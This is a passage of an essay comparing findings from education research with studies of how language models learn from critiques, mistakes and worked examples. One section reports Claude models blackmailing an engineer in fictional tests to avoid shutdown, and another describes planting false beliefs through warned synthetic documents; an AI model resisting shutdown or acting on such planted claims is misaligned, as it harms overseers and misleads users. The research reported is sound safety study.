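Both methods produced large gains on the puzzles and modest gains in mathematics. Feedback modeling did better on these tasks, while self-distillation did better in creative writing. Self-distillation became less effective when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. Rewarding both attempts generally didn't improve the first attempt, but Binary Matrix was a clear exception.

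The study has no group that trained on the larger model's solutions, so it shows that critiques raise scores a lot, but not that they work better than demonstrations. A model that solves 6% of logic puzzles might also improve a lot after training on good solutions.

### Comparing a model with itself

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on feedback without asking it for a revised answer. The model attempts a programming problem and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then computes the probabilities of the tokens in its attempt twice, once with the feedback in the prompt and once without. Training moves the probabilities computed without the feedback toward those computed with it.

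Suppose it has written "5y +" and has to choose the next piece of Tom's second line. These invented probabilities show what might happen.

| Next piece | Without the note | With the note | log(with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 20% | 90% | 1.50 |
| "1" | 70% | 5% | −2.64 |

Training makes "5" more probable and "1" less probable at this point. Where the note makes no difference, the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is 0 and nothing changes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, every piece of a wrong answer gets the same negative score, including the correct algebra after Tom's mistake. Formally, the training minimizes

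Σ KL( P(· | x, y so far) ‖ P(· | x, f, y so far) ),

where f is the feedback, the sum runs over every position in the attempt, and KL is a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The target is a set of probabilities, so nobody has to write a model answer.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems. The model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. Larger models gained more from it, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

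They also varied the feedback, in a design close to the four-group experiment described in the first section. Error messages take the place of a critique, and a correct solution from another of the model's attempts takes the place of a worked example.

| Feedback in the prompt | Accuracy with the feedback, before training (%) | Accuracy without it, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 32.5 | 39.9 |
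| Own correct solution | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Error messages and own solutions | 42.5 | 48.3 |

Adding error messages raised the model's score by 5.7 points over training on solutions alone. The standard version of the method shows an error message only when the model has found no correct solution to that problem. If that was also true here, the messages helped by giving the model something to learn from on the hardest problems, rather than by explaining solutions it already had. That would still be useful to a developer, who often has an error message but no solution.

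### The critic's extra knowledge

A critic often has information that the model lacks, so when critique produces better results, the extra information may be the cause. Zeng and colleagues tested this by withholding the answer key from the expert.

| Model, customer service | Action distillation, expert has the key | CAFT, expert has the key | CAFT, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 35.9 | 46.6 | 34.2 |
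| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.7 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 52.1 | 60.3 | 57.7 |

Removing the answer key lowered scores by 7.5 points on average, slightly more than CAFT's 7.1-point average lead over action distillation for these models. Both Gemma models ended up below action distillation. The comparison is unfair to critiques, because the corrected actions still came from an expert with the key, and corrections made without it would presumably be worse too. Still, a developer without an answer key shouldn't expect results close to the headline ones. Replacing the detailed critique instructions with minimal ones lowered scores less.

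When Gemma 4 31B critiqued itself, the only extra knowledge was the key, and CAFT beat action distillation by 2.7 points in customer service and 1.4 on WebShop. These margins are close to the 1.5 points by which self-written critiques beat self-written solutions in mathematics.

Wang and colleagues' results point the same way. When the weaker GPT-4o mini wrote the critiques, their lead over GPT-4o's solutions shrank from 6.7 points to 1.6. Mini's critiques still beat a stronger model's solutions, which is impressive, but a comparison with mini's own solutions would have been more informative. I would guess that critiques have a small advantage when the critic and the solver have the same knowledge, though the Llama result in mathematics shows that even this is not guaranteed.

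A critic doesn't have to be better at the task than the model it critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 3.8-billion-parameter model to critique a 14-billion-parameter one, and trained the larger model with an objective like that of Hübotter and colleagues. The larger model's score on instruction following rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a similar experiment on science questions, another model improved from 38.2% to 42.7%. This gain is doubtful, because 42.7% was the best of ten checks on the same 121 questions, and the last gave 39.3%.

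Jin and colleagues also used known answers to filter the weak critics' output, keeping a critique only if the stronger model's revised answer was correct. Their results therefore don't yet show that a weak critic can supervise a strong model on problems that nobody can check. The filter matters because bad critiques can do harm. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, most of the benefit of critique on science questions disappeared.

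In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) instead trained the critic, rewarding it when the other model's revised answer was correct. On MATH-500, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 36.6%, adding a fixed critic gave 39.6%, and training the critic as well gave 46.6%. These scores are for answers revised after seeing the critique, so they don't show how the model would do alone. They do suggest that a correct critique can be useless if the model can't act on it.

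Light and colleagues trained an agent without a separate critic. The agent attempted programming tasks, wrote an explanation of what had gone right or wrong, and trained only on that explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 44.2% to 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for reinforcement learning. The model did equally well when the researchers withheld the final verdict on each attempt, perhaps because it had already run its own tests.

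They also tested which parts of the explanations were useful. After one round of training on 64 problems, the solve rate was 50.6% when all the words had equal weight. Doubling the weight of the corrections raised it to 54.4%, and doubling the weight of the evidence raised it to 54.2%. The agents therefore seem to benefit from learning both what to do instead and why, though they were tested on the problems they had trained on.

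### The model's own attempts

Critiques usually respond to the model's own actions, while demonstrations show situations that an expert got into. If the demonstrations never show an expert recovering from a bad search, the agent may not learn how to recover from one. The advantage of critiques could therefore come from training on the model's own attempts, which a developer can also do with corrected actions. The results of Zeng and colleagues, averaged over the three smaller models, roughly separate the effect of critiques from the effect of training on the model's own attempts.

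| Training | Customer service (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| Expert demonstrations | 52.5 | 16.8 |
| Corrected actions on the model's own attempts | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| Critiques and corrected actions on the model's own attempts | 53.0 | 62.3 |

On WebShop, switching from demonstrations to corrections of the model's own attempts raised the score by 31.7 points, and adding critiques raised it by another 13.8, so most of CAFT's advantage over demonstrations there did not come from critiques. In customer service, the same switch lowered the score by 6.6 points and adding critiques raised it by 7.1, which left CAFT about level with demonstrations. The expert had the answer key when it wrote corrections but apparently not when it gave demonstrations, so the 31.7-point gain may not come entirely from using the model's own attempts.

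Hübotter and colleagues compared two ways of using the same feedback. The model solved 42.7% of the programming problems when they trained it on correct answers it had written with the feedback in view, and 48.8% when they instead adjusted its word probabilities at each point in its original attempts. This is better evidence for using a model's own attempts because no stronger model was involved. However, the second method also gives a separate signal for every word, which may explain part of the 6.1-point difference.

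Other experiments found much less benefit from training on a model's own attempts. In Critique Fine-Tuning, critiques of the model's own answers worked slightly worse than critiques of answers from the web. Light and colleagues got 49.2% when the agent kept making new attempts and explaining them, and 48.0% when it trained on a fixed set that it had produced at the start, a difference of six problems out of 500. Training on their own attempts may matter most for agents, because their early mistakes determine what they face next, whereas a model that answers a single mathematics question always starts from the same place as the expert.

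## Which classroom findings reappear in language models

A classroom finding carries over to language models if the same change to the material moves models' results in the same direction as students' results. That wouldn't show that models and students learn in the same way. A worked example might help a student because they don't have to search for a solution, and help a model because it shows which answer format the grading software accepts.

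Many of the relevant experiments use in-context learning, so they show what helps a model with its next answer, not what it would retain.

### Mistakes in the prompt

Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples helped students more when somebody explained the error. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models also need the explanation. The researchers gave seven models prompts with eight solved mathematics problems. One version of the prompt had only correct solutions, a second put a wrong solution before each correct one, and a third added GPT-4's explanation of what was wrong and how to fix it.

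One of the problems is to find the number of calories in a box of four bags of cookies, with 20 cookies in a bag and 20 calories in a cookie. The wrong solution calculates 400 calories in a bag and divides by 4, while the correct one calculates 80 cookies in the box and multiplies by 20 to get 1,600 calories. The explanation is that the calories in a bag should be multiplied by the number of bags.

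The table shows how often the models then solved new problems, averaged over four collections of problems.

| Model | Correct only (%) | Wrong and correct (%) | Wrong, explanation and correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70.6 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| Command R | 44.0 | 41.1 | 39.3 |
| Command R+ | 51.8 | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Command R, updated | 57.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| Command R+, updated | 60.4 | 63.6 | 60.5 |
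| Titan Text Express | 26.1 | 28.6 | 27.7 |
| WizardLM | 75.4 | 76.3 | 75.4 |
| Average | 55.1 | 56.7 | 54.8 |

Putting a wrong solution beside the right one worked best for six of the seven models, though the average gain over correct solutions alone was only 1.6 points. The models also had to judge other answers and repair wrong ones. Across all the tasks, the version with both solutions beat correct solutions alone in 85% of comparisons and the version with explanations in 88%.

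The wrong solutions also make the prompt longer, which might help by itself. To check this, Alazraki and colleagues added six more problems with correct solutions to the first version, which made the two prompts about equally long. The prompt with the eight pairs still did better in more than 80% of comparisons.

The models may not have needed GPT-4's explanations because they could work out the mistakes themselves. Human raters scored 300 explanations that models wrote for new answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.68 after prompts with only correct solutions and 0.98 after prompts with pairs. Adding GPT-4's explanations to the pairs raised it only to 1.01.

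So language models, like students, benefit from contrast, but they don't need to read an explanation with it. Writing one can still help. In CAFT, models that had to write the critique themselves did better than models that wrote only the corrected action. The seven models also date from 2024, and stronger ones may gain nothing from such pairs.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, got a different result with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Showing it one wrong and one correct example was never better than showing two correct ones, and was worse on four of seven tests. But the wrong and correct examples answered different questions. Like the bad pair of algebra expressions, they differed in much more than the mistake, so the model had no direct contrast.

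Liang and colleagues had more success using errors to choose correct examples. They looked for a similar question that the model had got wrong, then for a correct solution to a question like that one. Adding one example chosen this way raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points compared with two correct examples picked at random. The gain is small, but the method uses the same idea as a tutor who picks a student's next example based on their mistakes.

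### Near misses

A contrast helps students most when little else differs between the two cases. Computer scientists have a similar idea, which goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on how programs learn concepts. He argued for *near misses*, wrong examples that are almost right.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small language model, on school science questions, one to give correct answers and the other to give wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, the researchers subtracted the second copy's log-probability for each option from the first copy's and chose the option with the highest result.

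Suppose the question is which substance is a compound. The first copy gives "salt water" a score of −0.9 and "table salt" −1.0, so on its own it would narrowly choose the wrong one. The second copy, which has practised giving wrong answers, gives them −0.7 and −1.6. The differences are −0.2 for salt water and 0.6 for table salt, so together the copies get it right. (These scores are invented.)

The original model answered 60% of the questions correctly. Training on correct answers raised this to 66%, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Hamdan and Yuret then varied how plausible the wrong answers were. With answers such as "is playing the piano", taken from an unrelated test, accuracy reached only about 70%.

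A phrase about the piano contains no information about compounds, so some of the improvement must come from the scoring method. The other 11 points or so seem to come from plausible mistakes. However, those mistakes came from the same kind of multiple-choice options that the model later had to reject, and the method isn't easy to use for writing answers.

The second copy also improved very quickly, gaining nearly 15 points when the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128. Hamdan and Yuret reasonably conclude that so few wrong answers can't have taught the model much science and must have brought out knowledge it already had. Wrong answers couldn't help a student in this way if the student didn't know what a compound is.

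Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses on models that write full solutions. They trained one model to produce solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. They then trained other models to prefer the correct solution in a pair. The wrong solution was one of these plausible ones in some runs and an ordinary failed attempt in others. All the models had already gone through reinforcement learning.

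| Model | Reinforcement learning only (%) | Plus ordinary mistakes (%) | Plus plausible mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These are averages over seven tests. The paper's averages are lower because Di and colleagues divided the sum of the seven scores by eight. Plausible mistakes worked better than ordinary ones for all three models, but they improved on reinforcement learning alone by only about half a point. Ordinary mistakes made every model worse, so a developer who can't produce plausible ones might do better to leave mistakes out of training.

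The advantage of close contrasts probably carries over to language models too. The match with the classroom is loose, because education researchers varied how many features differed between two cases, whereas the language-model work varied how convincing a mistake was. The plausible mistakes also mostly involved wrong facts or theorems, while the ordinary ones mostly involved faulty logic, and that difference could matter more than closeness.

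### Specific notes and general advice

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compared specific notes with general advice for a model playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover. The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

They looked for moments when the model had misread evidence it already had, for example by miscopying one cell of a pattern. They had the model reply again many times from each of these moments, with nothing changed, with five added sentences of advice to check its work, or with an added computed note stating the fact it had missed. The table shows how often the model's next step matched that of a successful game.

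| Game | No help (%) | Advice to check (%) | Note with the fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR25 | 88 | 75 | 100 |
| R11L | 47 | 19 | 94 |
| FT09, level 2 | 6 | 0 | 50 |
| FT09, level 1 | 15 | 6 | 69 |
| TU93 | 9 | 13 | 25 |

The notes raised the average from 33% to 68%, while the advice lowered it to 23%. As with most specific feedback, the notes may have helped because they gave away the fact the model needed. With the advice, the model had to find that fact itself, which it evidently couldn't do.

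The wording also mattered. In another test, the model was given two computed descriptions of a move that had ended a level, and it ignored them in all 32 replies. When a person instead wrote a correction addressing the model's mistaken claim, the model used it in 10 of 16 replies. The sample is small, but this is some evidence for commenting on what the learner believes.

Better next steps did not lead to detectably higher scores over whole games. Aioanei and colleagues ran 975 games with a package of help that included such notes and 975 without it. The average scores were 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.0 to 1.7. The package contained several other kinds of help, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes. Correcting one mistake may not be enough in a long game, where many other things can go wrong.

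A researcher who tries a correction only once can also overestimate its effect. When Aioanei and colleagues restarted four failed games from a point shortly before the model got stuck, the model completed the level without help in 19 of 40 attempts, so a useless correction would have appeared to work about half the time. Education researchers use control groups for the same reason.

The immediate benefit of specific feedback therefore also appears in language models. It is equally unclear for models and for people whether specific feedback leads to better results in the end. In experiments by Goodman and colleagues, the advantage people gained from it disappeared after practice.

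Aioanei and colleagues also trained the model to check its work, using 736 replies that each contained a check. After the training, the model tested 82% of its proposed rules against the record of the game, up from 18%. But it completed 55 levels in 30 new games, compared with 141 before the training. Its replies were more than three times as long, and the time limit was the same. The training also changed other habits, so the checks may not have caused the drop. If they did, the problem would resemble the one with printed self-explanation prompts, which can waste a student's time.

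### Reasons and similar cases

Sweller and Cooper's worked examples helped only with problems that had the same structure, whereas explanations helped readers with new kinds of questions. The best evidence on whether reasons help models in new situations comes from ethics training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, responded when some Claude models did serious harm in fictional test scenarios to reach a goal, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to train Claude on similar scenarios in which it behaves well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

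| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22 |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

Most of the improvement came from adding reasons to the replies used for training. To get these reasons, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as thinking carefully about the role of AI agents and opposing deception. They then deleted the instructions and trained the model on the replies, a form of distillation. Claude behaved well with or without the instructions, but with them it put more effort into explaining why.

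In the last row's data, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the data looks quite different from the test. It worked as well as 28 times as much data about scenarios similar to the test. It also gave the best results in a broader audit of Claude's behavior, where training on similar scenarios had not helped. Training on similar scenarios is like memorizing the answers to last year's exam, which raises a student's score on those questions but doesn't improve their grasp of the subject.

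Training on advice was not enough by itself, though. Before training, Claude had compared each reply with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewritten the reply to fit better. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training, so the quality of the reasons in the replies seems to matter a great deal.

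Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Including reasons appears to help language models transfer what they learn, as it does students. But the model trained on good replies that included their reasons, not on comments about its own mistakes. Such replies are closer to well-explained worked examples, so the result is not strong support for critique. The evidence also comes from one company's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and moral behavior may not respond to training in the same way as algebra.

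### Examples for strong models

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a pattern in language models that resembles expertise reversal. Worked examples in the prompt clearly helped weak or old models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, solve mathematics problems. Stronger models, such as most of the Qwen2.5 series, usually did as well or better without them.

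Examples initially seemed to help the stronger models too, but the advantage disappeared once Cheng and colleagues corrected the grading. The grading software had taken the last number in a reply as the answer, and models without examples often lost points because they marked their answers differently. The examples had mainly taught the models the expected format.

Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the stronger models in most cases. These models seem to ignore examples they don't need. In people, expertise reversal supposedly comes from processing redundant information, so the mechanism in models would be different, even though the result is partly similar.

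A small Tamil model fits the pattern for beginners. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), worked examples raised its score on arithmetic word problems from 3 to 11 out of 12. They did not help with logic, ordering or sequences, and the overall improvement from 14 to 17 out of 40 could easily be due to chance.

Worked examples can also lower a model's scores. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied five models trained to write long reasoning traces. For each test problem, they added similar problems to the prompt, along with high-quality solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong model. On a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered scores by about 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered them by as much as 35.

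The models often treated the new problem as if it were the one in the example. In one case, the example forbade choosing two neighboring items, while the new problem only forbade choosing three chairs in a row. The model applied the example's stricter rule. This doesn't look much like expertise, since beginners make the same kind of mistake when they copy a solution without understanding it.

Wang, Liang and colleagues got better results when the model first compared the example with the new problem, wrote down which methods might be useful, and then solved the problem with the example no longer shown. GPT-4.1's score on the competition rose from 34% without an example to 48%. The extra steps may explain some of the gain, but the examples evidently contained information that the models could use once they had compared the two problems.

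Newer models are affected too. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and three other models 60 tasks that require a scientific formula. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy for each kind of example, with ten examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Economics (%) | Chemistry (%) | Physics (%) | Biology (%) | Geoscience (%) |
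|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 71.2 | 55.3 |
| Answers without steps | 72.7 | 59.8 | 85.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| Worked solutions to other tasks in the field | 77.5 | 62.2 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| Worked solutions to the same task | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 |

Expertise reversal does not consistently explain how examples with answers but no steps affected scores. These examples lowered GPT-5.2's score in economics, its best subject, and raised it in geoscience, its worst, as expertise reversal would predict. The other three models showed the same pattern in these two fields. But the examples did not lower GPT-5.2's score in physics, where it was almost as good as in economics, and they did lower it in chemistry, where it was fairly weak.

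Jang and colleagues offer a better explanation. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 less often derived its answer from a formula and more often estimated it from the numbers in the examples. In one economics task, it used the right formula without examples and got 1,481.5, but with examples it interpolated between the two nearest ones and got 1,544.8. In geoscience, it often identified the right law but misinterpreted a "shift" in depth or distance, and the examples showed the intended meaning.

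The last row is the strongest evidence against a simple reversal. Worked solutions to the same task raised even the economics score to nearly 100%, so a strong model can still benefit from an example that fits the task. The results are closer to what Sweller and Cooper found in algebra.

Weaker models also don't always benefit more from correct examples. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant details to correct examples, such as the weight of the marbles in a problem about counting them. Examples altered in ways like this lowered accuracy, especially for smaller models and on harder tasks. In people, by contrast, redundant information is thought to hurt mainly experts.

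Expertise reversal therefore only partly carries over to language models. Examples often stop helping stronger models with mathematics, but when they make results worse, the cause seems to be that the model copies them or that they fit the question poorly. *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) also reports that the best number of examples depends on the model and the type of task.

Kalyuga and colleagues followed the same apprentices as they improved, but none of these studies followed a single model in that way. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 72B differ in size, age and training data as well as in skill. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so they could give each copy the same problems with and without worked examples. If the examples helped the early copies and hindered the later ones, that would be much better evidence of a reversal.

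## Where the comparison between students and models fails

A student who sees a solution under the heading "This is wrong" is unlikely to copy it on the next test, and a language model that reads the same page in its prompt will probably not copy it either. Training a model to reproduce the page is riskier, because models can learn a false claim from a document while learning almost nothing from the warning.

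### Warnings that don't work in training

Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues demonstrated this in *Negation Neglect* (2026). They made up six false claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences at the start and end of each document saying that the story was made up and that readers should not believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, on each set of documents and asked it 50 questions about the claim.

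| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true (%) |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3 |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6 |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4 |

The model mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its prompt, so it could evidently use the warnings there. In training, the warnings removed only about 4% of the belief the documents would otherwise have produced. Results were similar with a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. A smaller Qwen model did no better with documents that labeled the story as fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true.

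Two changes did reduce belief in the false claims. When the added text also gave the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, belief fell to 39.9%. The other change, tested on two claims, was to put the denial inside the sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win"). Belief was then 0% for the Sheeran claim and 7% for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. The model denied that Holloway was a dentist when asked openly, but still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank.

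The training penalty may explain this difference, though this is an inference. To predict an article about Sheeran's training facility, the model has to make text that fits his victory more probable. It can learn the warning separately, as text that tends to come before and after such articles. But it can't predict the sentence "Ed Sheeran did not win" without predicting the "not".

A model can also learn to predict documents without believing their claims. Mayne and colleagues trained a model on documents with warnings about a 2015 eruption of Vesuvius that never happened, mixed with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model predicted new documents of this kind as well as a model trained without those answers, but mostly didn't believe the eruption had happened. When the researchers removed the answers and continued training, its belief in the eruption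 rose quickly. They conclude that training is biased toward representing claims as true.

Part of the trouble may come from how models represent negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before their developers had trained them to follow instructions. An internal signal that separated true from false statements about cities and countries depended on whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not". Later training corrected the models' answers. This can't fully explain the results with Sheeran, because that model handled the warnings well when they were in its prompt.

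In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found the same effect in the much smaller Qwen3-8B. After training on documents in which the claims were labeled fictional, the model identified those claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

The problem extends to behavior. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each prefaced with a note that the model should not respond like this. The model misbehaved roughly as often as one trained on the same conversations without the note, though this did not hold for every model they tested.

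*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a similar result for code. Llama 3.2 3B wrote insecure code in 16.7% of its answers before training and in 83.3% after training on insecure code. When the code in the training data came with warnings such as "DO NOT USE", the rate was 76.7%. Training on prose descriptions of the same security flaws, without code, raised the rate to only 33.3%.

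That experiment is weaker evidence. All the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so each probably comes from about 30 answers, and such a small sample could easily miss a 20-point difference. Every answer from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning, so the model had learned to write bad code and label it as bad. That is still a problem for someone who wants working code, but it isn't quite the same as ignoring the label. Telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced the rate of insecure code to zero.

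### Objections to the training setup

Some readers of *Negation Neglect* suspected that the training was too aggressive. They suggested smaller weight adjustments and more varied documents, closer to how models first learn from the internet. Mayne and colleagues agree that this is worth trying. They think models may have seen too few documents of this kind to learn what such warnings mean, but their small-scale attempts to teach this had mixed or negative results.

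Others wondered whether the effect comes from LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of weights added to the original model. Mayne and colleagues got stable results with different numbers of added weights, but they didn't test training all of a model's weights.

One objection is that models have presumably read a lot of text about Harry Potter and still treat him as fictional. But many other documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model doesn't need a warning in the text itself. In an experiment outside the paper, half of the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence that mentioned it. Models trained on these documents rejected the more far-fetched claims almost completely.

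Retracted scientific papers would be a more natural test, since journals often leave the original text in place and just add a notice. In rough early checks, some models repeated a retracted finding when asked about the topic, although they correctly reported the retraction when asked about the paper. These checks aren't clear evidence, because the training data may also have included copies without the notice. The effect is well established for concentrated training on one claim, but it's uncertain how often it occurs when models are trained on ordinary text.

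### People also believe what they hear often

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often they were repeated. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of 0.37. The table shows how the effect changed when people learned that a statement was false or doubtful.

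| Information that came with the statement | Effect of repetition on belief (g) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 287 |
| Any sign that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| A "false" label | 0.04 | 5 |
| Doubtful wording ("it is unlikely that") | −0.57 | 7 |
| An unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Feedback straight away | −0.91 | 2 |
| Feedback later | −1.12 | 7 |

On average, people who had learned that a statement was false found it less believable than one they had never seen. The warnings in *Negation Neglect* did not have this effect on models, so people and models differ here.

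But this difference is smaller than it looks, because people can evidently read a label and fail to use it later. Plain "false" labels had no reliable effect on people, and neither did general warnings that some statements might be false. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* describes an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which repeated false headlines gained credibility even when each one had carried a label calling it false. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports no significant difference between people's later ratings of statements from advertisements and statements from scientific studies.

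The effect in the human experiments is also milder. Repetition leads people to rate obscure statements as slightly more true, whereas the models asserted that Sheeran had won a famous race. Repetition doesn't reliably make people believe extremely implausible statements, but nobody has asked people to read 10,000 articles about Sheeran's victory, so we don't know how that would affect them.

Having people judge whether each statement is true when they first see it reduced the effect of repetition to 0.10. Ordinary training on documents has no such step, but training on critiques does, because the model has to write a judgment of what it has read. This might also protect models from the effect of repetition, but that is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

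### Learning mathematics from wrong solutions

Training models on wrong solutions often makes them much better at mathematics, although it should presumably make them worse if they learn the false claims they are trained to write.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. About 22,000 of the solutions reached the right answer and 26,000 didn't. The researchers trained some models on only the correct solutions and others on only the incorrect ones. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests after training with the usual penalty.

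| Model | Before training (%) | Correct solutions (%) | Incorrect solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these models and two versions of the penalty, training on incorrect solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that training on correct ones did. The models even got better at the problems whose incorrect solutions they had trained on. Qwen3 4B solved about 13% of these problems before training, 34.6% after training on incorrect solutions, and 36.4% after training on correct ones.

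Many of the wrong solutions were nearly right. One problem asks for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. In both the correct and the incorrect solution, each numerator cancels the next denominator. The incorrect one starts the count at 2 instead of 1, which gives 503/2 instead of 502. A model that learns to write this solution practices everything needed for the right answer except the starting point.

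The models could also already do much of the mathematics. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B got only 6.9% of its attempts right, but it solved 50.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training on incorrect solutions, those figures rose to 25.9% and 56.1%. So the training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yu and colleagues argue that it learned to work through problems in an organized way, and they got similar gains by training models only on problems the models could already solve.

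In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested how bad a solution can be before training on it stops helping a model. They trained Gemma 2 2B on solutions to competition problems and recorded its best score during each training run. Before training, the model solved 12% of the test problems without examples in its prompt.

| Training data | Best score (%) |
|---|---|
| Solutions written by people | 17 |
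| A stronger model's correct solutions | 23 |
| The stronger model's incorrect solutions | 19 |
| Correct solutions, with a quarter deliberately nonsensical | 18 |
| Half nonsensical | 14 |
| Three-quarters nonsensical | 12 |
| All nonsensical | 8 |

The nonsensical solutions contained invented formulas and false lemmas, and training only on them made the model worse. Training on the ordinary incorrect solutions worked slightly better than training on solutions written by people. Chandra and colleagues think this is because a model learns more easily from text written by a similar model. When a model rephrased the human solutions without changing the mathematics, the score after training on them rose from 17% to 20%.

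A correct answer is also a poor indicator of sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten solutions with correct answers and ten with wrong ones. They found fundamental flaws in four of the correct group and only minor problems in six of the wrong group. Correctness mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The same model scored 36% on Countdown after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on incorrect ones.

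Tian, Ma and colleagues got an even stranger result in *Learning from Mistakes* (2026). They trained five models on Qwen3-8B's solutions to either mathematics problems or general questions, then tested them on both. The results below are averages over the five models.

| Training subject | Test subject | Correct solutions (%) | Incorrect solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 50.4 | 49.8 |
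| Mathematics | General reasoning | 53.4 | 65.3 |
| General questions | Mathematics | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| General questions | General reasoning | 64.4 | 62.0 |

Models trained on wrong solutions did slightly worse in the subject they had practiced but better in the other subject. Tian and colleagues suggest that mistakes are more varied than correct solutions, so a model trained on them is less likely to settle on a narrow way of answering.

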